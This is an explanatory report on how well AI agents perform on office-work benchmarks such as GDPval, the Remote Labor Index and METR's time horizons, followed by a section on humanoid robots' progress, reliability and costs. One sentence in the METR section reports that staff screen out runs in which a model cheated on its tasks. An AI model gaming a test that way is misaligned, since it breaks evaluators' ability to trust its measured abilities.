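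The test closest to an invoice clerk's work is AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, ran a version of it in July with 657 tasks in finance, HR, sales, customer support and similar departments. The agents worked in 40 simulated applications, including Gmail, Google Sheets and Slack. Claude Fable 5 met 48.6% of the objectives without breaking any of the business rules, and Claude Opus 4.8 met 48.5%. In the public edition, Zapier plants misleading records among the genuine ones, and a program checks what the agent has left in each application (*ShellBench*, 2026). A clerk who met only half of her objectives would lose her job, but stronger models have come out since July, and the misleading records make the tasks harder than a clerk's usual work.

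### Tests of office tasks

Researchers at MIT got a higher figure under easier conditions in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). They took tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation and kept those with a substantial text component on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these tasks, they wrote about 12,000 specific cases and gave each one to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 matched an average worker and a 9 was better.

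Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. In office and administrative support, 63.9% scored at least 7. The newest models in the study date from 2025 and the average includes small ones, so today's best would presumably do better. However, every prompt contained all the information the task required, and the models answered in no more than 700 words, without opening files or writing to anyone. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens himself warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms could automate today.

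GDPval, the OpenAI study by Patwardhan and colleagues mentioned earlier, tests AI on producing finished documents. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, and a task takes a person about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. A clerk might do some of these tasks, such as preparing a price quotation for a client from a spreadsheet or answering an inquiry about a government savings plan. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that by February the experts had preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work 60% of the time and called it a tie another 14%.

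A model can win such comparisons and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised, because the experts judge which document is better, while an employer also cares how bad the worst ones are. If an agent writes better sales quotes than a colleague three times in four but gets the price wrong in one of the others, somebody has to check them all.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents on messier office work. Its 480 tasks are set in 33 "worlds", each with the files and software that a banker, consultant or corporate lawyer would use. According to Brand and Burnham, the files include duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about other clients, so the agent has to work out which are relevant. Each task takes an expert about two hours, but the best model in February, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 30%. The professionals who wrote the tasks had revised them to make them harder for models, which lowers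 the score by an unknown amount.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of occupations, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. More than 250 specialists helped to collect the tasks, and most of them contributed projects they had already completed in their own work. Many of the tasks took days or weeks. A task is included only if its result can be checked, usually by a program that compares the agent's files with a hidden reference. One task is to calculate legal fees from a billing register under a particular jurisdiction's rules.

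In June the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, but none of those in the hardest of three tiers. On a revised set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4%. Snorkel AI had Opus 5.5 at 38.2% on an earlier set, so some of the rise comes from the change of tasks, but the gain within half a year is still large.

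Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% when partly finished work earns credit. The gap between that and 45.9% matters to an employer because it consists of mostly correct work whose errors a person must still find and fix.

The newest models score lower on more specialised tests. On Snorkel AI's benchmarks, the best pass rates are about 25% for financial workflows, 18% for revenue operations and 31% for insurance underwriting. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* contains 50 professional tax assignments, with 1,789 files in total, and agents must notice issues that the client has missed. The top model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, meets at least 95% of the marking criteria in 10.8% of attempts. Both companies wrote their own tests and had a reason to choose hard cases, because a benchmark that every model passes is of little use to them. A clerk's ordinary work is therefore probably easier than these scores suggest.

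### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index partly avoids that problem because clients, not test-makers, commissioned most of the work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought samples of past projects from freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240. Each has a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Three human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the evaluators agree about 94% of the time.

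An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work was at least as good as the professional's. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. A figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 also circulated. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covers only the 218 projects evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model, and that the rate would be 14.6% if the model had failed all the others. With 240 projects, chance alone could move a result near 16% by four or five points in either direction.

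Better testing conditions account for part of the increase. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts until they passed or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. If every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, which is more than the professionals' average price. Most attempts stopped before the limit, so the true cost was lower, but somebody would still have had to pick out the acceptable results.

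The index measures clerical work less well than its name implies, because its projects are mostly visual and technical, such as 3D models, animations, architectural plans and audio. Most clerks never need to redraw an engagement ring with a different stone, so an agent's failure at that task is little evidence of how well it would do their work. *Remote Labor Index* also leaves out work that requires contact with other people and work whose results take time to appear. Chasing a supplier for a missing invoice involves both. The automation rate could therefore understate how well agents would handle a clerk's routine entries and overstate how well they would handle the rest of the job.

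| Test | Who or what judges | Best result | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts, comparing with a professional's work | 74% wins or ties (GPT-5.2 Pro) | February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | An AI, using experts' criteria | 30% (Opus 4.6) | February 2026 |
| AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis version | Objectives met with no rule broken | 48.6% (Fable 5) | July 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators, as a client would | 15.8% (Fable 5) | July 2026 |
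| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Mostly programs | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | November 2026 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | At least 95% of criteria met | 10.8% (Sonnet 5.5) | Autumn 2026 |

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted the judge until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models, which passed about 3% of projects. When the team tested it on two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its pass rates for the newer ones were two to three times as high as the human evaluators'.

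The team's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A judge would notice this only by opening the model. Scores that depend on AI judges may therefore overstate the abilities of the newest systems, though the risk is smaller where the judge only checks facts against a list, as in APEX-Agents.

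### METR's time horizon

Several of the earliest forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability in hours of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a version whose tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as the task's length. A model then tries each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which it cheated, and fit a curve to the rest.

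The curve is a logistic one, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)ᵏ)

where T is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When T equals h, the fraction is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 80%.

For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, the two horizons are at least 16 hours and about 3 hours. A curve through those points has a k of about 0.83. If that curve held for shorter tasks, success would reach 95% only on tasks of about 27 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of under four minutes, roughly the time the clerk in the earlier example needs for one invoice. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could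 distort the result. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a model with a 16-hour horizon can still make mistakes on small jobs.

The 50% figure is an average over tasks of that length, and an agent's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

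METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite contains too few tasks that the best models fail. An upgrade in January increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but METR (2026) counted only 31 that took eight hours or more. The following month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger suite nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to tell whether progress had sped up or the model had done well by chance on a handful of tasks.

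METR's chart shows every tenfold increase in time horizon as the same size, but some are much harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

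In November, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new round of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continues for some abilities on new, much longer tasks, but the models are weaker on new tasks that are more open-ended. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A clerk needs neither skill, but she does have to make decisions that no program can mark, such as whether to believe a supplier's excuse.

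### Longer tasks are not always harder

Forecasting office automation by when the time horizon reaches a working day, a week or a month works only if length is what makes office tasks hard for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that the AI success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

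If the success rate doesn't fall with project length, there is no length at which it crosses 50%, so a time horizon for this work has no meaning. Applying METR's time horizons to freelance work can also be badly misleading. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and the median freelance project took 11.5 hours. On that basis, one would have expected the model to complete about half the projects, but it completed 4.17%.

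Mertens and colleagues found something similar in text-based work. When a task was ten times longer, the success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, and by about three in office and administrative support. Their curve is a quarter as steep as the one they get from METR's data.

When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement in success produces a large increase in the time horizon. In the MIT data, the length of task that a model could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's trend, but each doubling corresponded to a rise in success of only about two percentage points. At an 80% success rate, the feasible length never exceeded about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that pace continues, they expect it to reach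 88% to 97% by 2030, counting work as a success if it is just good enough to use.

These findings also have weaknesses. A task that takes a person a week may become much easier when someone condenses it into a prompt with a 700-word answer, which could flatten the MIT curve. Freelance projects can be long because they involve many small details rather than a long chain of reasoning. METR deliberately excludes that kind of length. It would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it reserves longer figures for work in which each step depends on earlier ones.

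METR's distinction fits the clerk rather well. She works about 160 hours a month, mostly on short tasks, plus some threads that stay open for weeks and need a few minutes at a time. An agent could do the short tasks with a time horizon far below 160 hours. But it would need to be right almost every time, and to remember in the third week what a supplier promised in the first.

### Are the tests too self-contained?

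Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI could take over a profession. In these tests, the agent gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. At work, people go back and forth with each other to find out what is wanted, and they keep the company's policies and plans in mind. The test-makers have also removed personal and confidential data, which may make the files simpler than real ones. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents score well, workers will spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

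METR similarly says that its own tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Its researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program runs automatic checks.

A defender of the tests can reply that the conditions limit the AI as well. An agent being tested can't ask the client to clarify an ambiguous brief, but in an office it could send a message. METR's human testers also work without background knowledge, so the comparison is fair for a new employee or an outside contractor. Freelancers, too, usually work from a brief with little knowledge of the client's business. And a test can be useful without covering the whole job if its scores rise and fall with usefulness at work, which Brand and Burnham themselves expect.

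Newer tests also address part of the objection directly. AutomationBench includes business rules and deceptive records. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) sets connected assignments in which earlier experience can help with later ones. It also describes another benchmark, ClawMark, in which the contents of the agent's applications change during a job lasting several days.

The objection is strongest against GDPval, where scores are high and the agent receives everything it needs. It matters less for the other tests, where agents still fail most tasks even in simplified surroundings. If scores rise above 90%, self-containment will become the main reason for doubt. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, adds that most such tests measure whether an agent gets the work done and how well, but don't show whether a company can rely on it in daily operation.

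### Chains of steps, checks and second attempts

In the earlier invoice example, 20 steps at 99% accuracy each gave a correct invoice about 82% of the time. At 95% accuracy per step, that falls to about 36% (0.95²⁰).

Checking can recover much of the loss. Suppose the agent checks each step, catches 80% of its errors, and retries the step once when it finds one. Out of 100 steps, it makes 5 errors on average and misses one of them. It retries the other 4 steps and gets 5% of those wrong again, or 0.2 on average. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1.2%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%, nearly as high as if the agent made one-fifth as many errors in the first place.

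This assumes that mistakes happen at random. If the agent has misunderstood the company's tax code, it will make the same mistake on the second attempt and miss it when checking its work. Suppose half of the errors are like that. Then, in every 100 steps, 2.5 have an error that the agent can't detect or fix, 0.5 have a random error that the check misses, and 0.1 fail again on the retry. The error rate is 3.1%, and the agent completes the chain only 53% of the time.

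| Accuracy of each step | Checking | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 82% |
| 95% | None | 36% |
| 95% | Catches 80% of errors, one retry | 79% |
| 95% | The same, but half of the errors are misunderstandings that it never catches | 53% |

Misunderstandings seem to be common. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, often for lack of specialist knowledge. GPT-5 failed some tasks on all six attempts, which also suggests misunderstanding, since a seventh attempt would probably have failed too. Because failures can repeat on the same tasks, it helps to know how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts, which APEX-Agents reports for eight attempts. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would pass all eight attempts on only about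 6% of tasks, whereas one that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks would score 70%. An employer could use the second agent straight away by giving it only those tasks.

Having another AI check the work helps, but the checker misses some faults. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic agent improved the freelance work. But its AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects the AI judge approved must have been unacceptable.

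Invoice entry is one of the easier tasks to check, because ordinary software can confirm that the amounts add up and match the purchase order, whereas no program can confirm that a reminder had the right tone. An agent can also correct a wrong entry before anyone sees it, but it can't take back a payment or an email.

Suppose a clerk processes 400 invoices a month at three minutes each, which takes 20 hours. An agent that gets 79% right leaves about 86 wrong, and a person has to check every invoice to find them. If each check takes a minute and each wrong invoice takes three minutes to redo, the total is about 11 hours, so the agent saves a little under half of the work. Now suppose the agent marks 100 invoices as doubtful, and these include all the wrong ones. The person redoes only those, which takes five hours. An agent that reliably flagged its likely errors could therefore save much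 more time, even if it made just as many.

### Agents in use

Workplace records avoid many of the problems with tests, since the tasks are whatever people need done. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their employees' use of AI. He concludes that real research work is much messier than benchmark work, and that the tasks agents can complete in it are much shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

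Naam blames the way researchers choose test tasks. They need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and those tasks are tidy. His explanation is consistent with METR's own results on messy tasks and the weaker performance on open-ended work in its November update.

Naam's data may understate the progress. As agents improve, people tend to give them harder jobs, which can hold down the success rate. The figures also come from researchers at two AI companies, who are unusually good at using agents but whose work is less routine than a clerk's, so the success rate in an accounts department could be higher or lower. Naam almost entirely leaves out Anthropic, whose reported acceleration moved the forecasts in November, because it hasn't released data of the same quality.

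Outside the AI industry, employers' trust in agents has grown more slowly than benchmark scores. After Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range in May, the newsletter fasterplease argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that such a record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Their caution is reasonable given the figures above. The best agent meets about half of its objectives in a simulated office, and AI judges pass a good deal of bad work, so a finance director has good reason to keep a person in charge of payments.

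Companies also have to pay to install an agent. Mertens and colleagues gave each model the facts it needed, which in a real company may be in several systems, in a colleague's memory or behind a legal restriction. They expect the cost of installation to put off smaller firms in particular. A company with 50 invoice clerks can spread the cost of connecting an agent to its accounts over all of them, while a company with one clerk has to recover it from the few hours a month the agent saves.

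## How close are today's humanoid robots to holding a job, and at what cost?

No humanoid robot on sale in late 2026 could take over the kitchen worker's job. A small number of humanoids work in warehouses and factories, where they move boxes or metal parts from one known place to another, usually more slowly than a person and often behind a fence. The machines have become much cheaper, but the cost of their work depends at least as much on their speed and how many hours they last as on their purchase price.

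### Why running and dancing say little about work

In April 2026, a humanoid built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). Four months later, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record (Ibrahim and Chan, *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans*, 2026). The winning time was 8.86 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The fastest robot of the previous year took more than 20 seconds.

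Robots can learn to run or dance largely in simulation, where a program practises a movement thousands of times on a virtual copy of the body. This works well because the simulation has to reproduce little besides the robot and the ground. As Brian Machado, who heads the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Hindustan Times explains that a robot trained this way performs its routine perfectly until it meets a kerb or a small child that was not in the simulation, and then it falls over. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem.

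Objects are much harder to simulate than a floor because they respond differently when a hand closes on them, as a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water do, and some change shape. Handling them also leaves less room for error. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Nearly everything a kitchen worker does after walking in requires that greater precision.

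Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails. A person who can run a half-marathon can usually also carry a tray of glasses. Rodney Brooks told Scientific American after the April race that such performances mislead because people see a robot do one thing well and assume it has the general competence of a human who could do the same.

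### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who was tired of watching robots box, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a competition with 15 household tasks in five events. He filmed himself doing the tasks to set the reference times. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot, with or without wheels, had to do a task without human control and within ten times Holson's own time, shown in an uncut video at normal speed.

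Holson chose the tasks to be too hard for the standard method, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. The person steering can't feel how hard the robot is pushing and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. The robot has no sense of touch, and Holson guessed that its movements were accurate to between 1 and 3 cm. That is enough to fold a towel, but using a spray bottle takes one strong finger that moves separately from the others, and opening a door with a round knob takes a firm twist followed by a push along exactly the right arc.

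| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Unlock a door with a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
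| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

*The first set of tasks, with the position in January 2026.*

Holson expected robots to win some bronze medals in the first month or two and silver and gold ones over the next six months, with the hardest tasks lasting a year or a year and a half, he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. For the dress shirt, his original post gave 3 to 10 years. IHMC Robotics got through the first door in October, in 18 seconds. Then, on 22 December, the Californian company Physical Intelligence published videos of ten of the tasks. (Some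 reports say eleven, probably because its robot also peeled an orange, but with a metal tool, which broke the rules.)

In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence reports that it took a model already trained on many kinds of robot work and trained it further for each task, usually with less than nine hours of new recordings. The earlier robot training was essential, because a model that had learned only from images and text failed every task even after training on the same recordings.

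The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and on average got 72% of the way through. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, according to Understanding AI. With a 52% chance at each task, a robot would complete five in a row about 4% of the time. The company says it did not try to maximize the success rate, so a longer effort would presumably have produced a better one. It also relaxed some conditions. Some of the robots had no mobile base, and the key lay on a table, whereas Holson had wanted someone to drop it into the robot's hand.

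The result still changed Holson's mind about what robots need. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter and turning a key would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence used only cameras, including one close to the fingers that showed the knife bending and the bread squashing. Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. He didn't shorten his estimate further because a robot that can turn one sock inside out may fail with another sock, on another table or under a different lamp, and each step towards handling such variety seems to take ten times as much data.

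In January 2026, Holson published a harder set of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several, such as catching an egg, require fast movement, which no task in the first set did. Holson added the ketchup task in response to readers who had complained that the robots were waving the sponge about without cleaning anything.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
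| Tools | Remove every trace of a ketchup spill | Hammer in a nail | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Sort a hand of cards while holding it |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the rubbish | Get into a car and fasten the seat belt |

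*The second set of tasks, January 2026.*

By early September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of nobody who had announced a solution to any of the 15. In late November, The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* said that robots "struggle to fold a bedsheet". The slowdown after the first set is striking, but the lack of announcements is weak evidence that robots can't do the tasks. One company solved most of the first set, in what it called an unfocused project, and it may have been working on other things in 2026.

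Both sets also consist of short tasks. Holson needed under five minutes for the duvet cover, so a robot would have 46 minutes. A kitchen shift lasts hours, and the worker has to remember which pans are soaking and which shelf is full. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's most recent model can hold up to 15 minutes of its own activity in memory, and no current model is reliable enough to complete dozens of different subtasks in a row.

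### Which tasks robots can do without help

Holson's tasks test the limits of what robots can do. Rivière and Denain instead looked for the point at which robots become useful. In February 2026 they sorted 14 tasks into five stages, based on the evidence on reliability, speed, cost and "transfer", the ability to cope with new objects and places. They assessed the best robot for each task, humanoid or not.

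| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial production | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
| Pilot use | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish; watering plants; connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys |
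| Early research | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |

The two tasks in commercial production are done mainly by robots that aren't humanoid. In Amazon's warehouses, a fixed arm called Vulcan picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, in an area closed to people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads containers, seems to lift heavy boxes faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable. The table therefore gives an upper limit for humanoids, and for most industrial jobs a buyer would do better with another kind of robot.

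Kitchen cleaning is in the second-lowest stage because no robot has done all of it. The American company Figure AI has shown a humanoid that loads a dishwasher, adds detergent and starts the cycle, about 40% slower than a person. But it handled only larger items, not forks or knives. Physical Intelligence's robots have wiped counters and scrubbed a greasy pan, some of them in homes they had not seen before. Nobody had tested the robots on dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher, which kitchen workers deal with every day.

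Laundry robots do better when the task is narrow. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed and with 99.4% success. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took it at least ten times as long as a person. A laundry that washes only hotel towels could already use a robot like DYNA's.

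Average scores for robots are hard to interpret for the same reason. The 88% failure rate in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) comes from Stanford University's AI Index. It is far worse than Physical Intelligence's 48%, but both rates depend on which tasks the testers chose and how much the robots had practiced each one.

Some of the ratings may already be out of date. In August the start-ups Generalist and Skild AI each said that their latest models could do a new task after a single human demonstration, and Skild said this worked for tasks of up to ten minutes. If customers can repeat this with their own objects, it would ease the problem that Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle. But Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may not manage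 one with buckles.

### Humanoids at work

Most humanoids aren't yet used commercially for any of this. Counterpoint found that over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports similar figures from the share prospectus of Unitree, the largest manufacturer. Of the more than 5,500 humanoids Unitree sold in 2025, 70% to 74% went to universities and research institutes and only about 9%, or about 500 robots, went to industrial use.

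A robot made by Galbot has a job in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, where a writer for Understanding AI watched it in May 2026. It took boxes of medicine off a shelf one at a time and dropped them into a chute for delivery workers. Each box took about 40 seconds, or about 90 an hour. Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Somebody had to train the robot to pick up each new product, but this took only five minutes. The writer found that almost every humanoid in use does this kind of work, which is too varied for ordinary automation but still simple enough for the robot's AI.

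Figure AI has published the most detailed record from a factory. Its humanoid loaded sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for eleven months, until November 2025. Interesting Engineering reports that it loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, and that it worked ten-hour shifts daily. Ten-hour shifts every weekday for eleven months would total about 2,400 hours, so the robot must have worked on only about half of those days or stood idle for much of each shift. BMW has not disputed the figures. They don't show how often a person had to step in, which an employer would want to know before replacing a worker.

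Agility Robotics, an American company, has more customers. Its two-legged robot, Digit, carries totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use to move goods. Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at one site of the logistics company GXO, according to Infobae's *Agility debutó en la bolsa como la primera empresa de robots humanoides* (2026). Agility reports that its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine sites. So far it has kept them in enclosures, away from human workers, because a falling Digit could injure someone.

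Agility, which listed its shares in New York on 5 November 2026, disclosed revenue of about $1.8 million and a net loss of $138.1 million for 2025. da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that 64% of the revenue came from related parties, and that more than half of it reportedly came from five robots that one of Agility's investors bought. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $174,000, less than the price of one Digit robot.

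Agility is depending on its next model, Digit 5, for which it reports more than $300 million in orders. Krishna writes in *Agility Robotics Becomes First US Humanoid Robotics Company to Go Public* that Agility has designed it to work beside people without barriers. According to Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, the robot is meant to put down its load and squat when it meets a safety problem it can't interpret. But the first customers won't receive Digit 5 until the first half of 2027, and the orders depend on the robot meeting targets for availability and placement accuracy that Agility has not published. The orders show that a large customer wants such a robot at that price, if Agility can build it.

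Home robots are further behind. Early customers of 1X's humanoid, Neo, expected to receive it in February 2026. *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026) reports that 1X said it would miss that date but start shipping later in the year. The company opened a factory in May and claimed more than 10,000 advance orders, but in July Interesting Engineering could find no independent confirmation of deliveries. In early September 1X was still aiming to ship by the end of the year and had excluded families with young children from its trial. Understanding AI expects some of the first home robots to rely heavily on remote operators.

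Reflex Robotics, in New York, openly uses remote human operators. Its robot has arms and a head on a wheeled base, and people in lower-wage countries steer it through warehouse work, each overseeing several machines, according to Inc. Russia. GXO is testing it. Such a robot can take over a warehouse worker's tasks without any advance in AI, but the employer saves only the difference in wages and the operators' time when the software can run the robot alone.

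### Heat, batteries, falls and wear

Overheating limits how long these machines can work, so a better control model would not by itself get them through a full shift. Motors that hold up a body and a load produce heat, and small ones can't shed it quickly. In 2025 researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser universities found that their humanoid overheated after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched. Unitree's G1, one of the most common models, could once carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it needed 30 to 60 minutes of rest. In July, Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said it now manages 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 of rest, according to Understanding AI, which means it works between a third and 60% of the time. Unitree designs its robots to be cheap, so more expensive ones may do better.

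Battery life is a second limit. Reflex claims more than 16 hours for its wheeled robot, against two or three for robots on legs. The comparison favours its own product, but Rivière and Denain found similar battery lives of about two hours for the best four-legged robots and 10 to 20 for wheeled ones. A larger battery extends a walking robot's running time less than one might expect, because the robot has to carry the extra weight. Factories can keep work going by swapping batteries or buying spare robots, but both add to the cost.

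Most legged humanoids also have to balance actively, so they fall when they lose power. Holson adds that a robot about to fall is dangerous even if it saves itself, because it has to throw a leg forward very fast. Some faults appear only after long use. Several of Agility's robots began to collapse whenever they crouched, and worked normally again once they stood up. Agility's technical chief, Pras Velagapudi, told Understanding AI that engineers eventually found the cause: a circuit board in the leg had flexed slightly with every step until crouching pulled a cable loose. Wheels avoid most of these problems if the workplace has no stairs.

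Hands and arms wear out too. Every movement of a joint bends the wires that run through it, and they eventually break. Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, enough for one bend about every two seconds over 12,000 hours of work.

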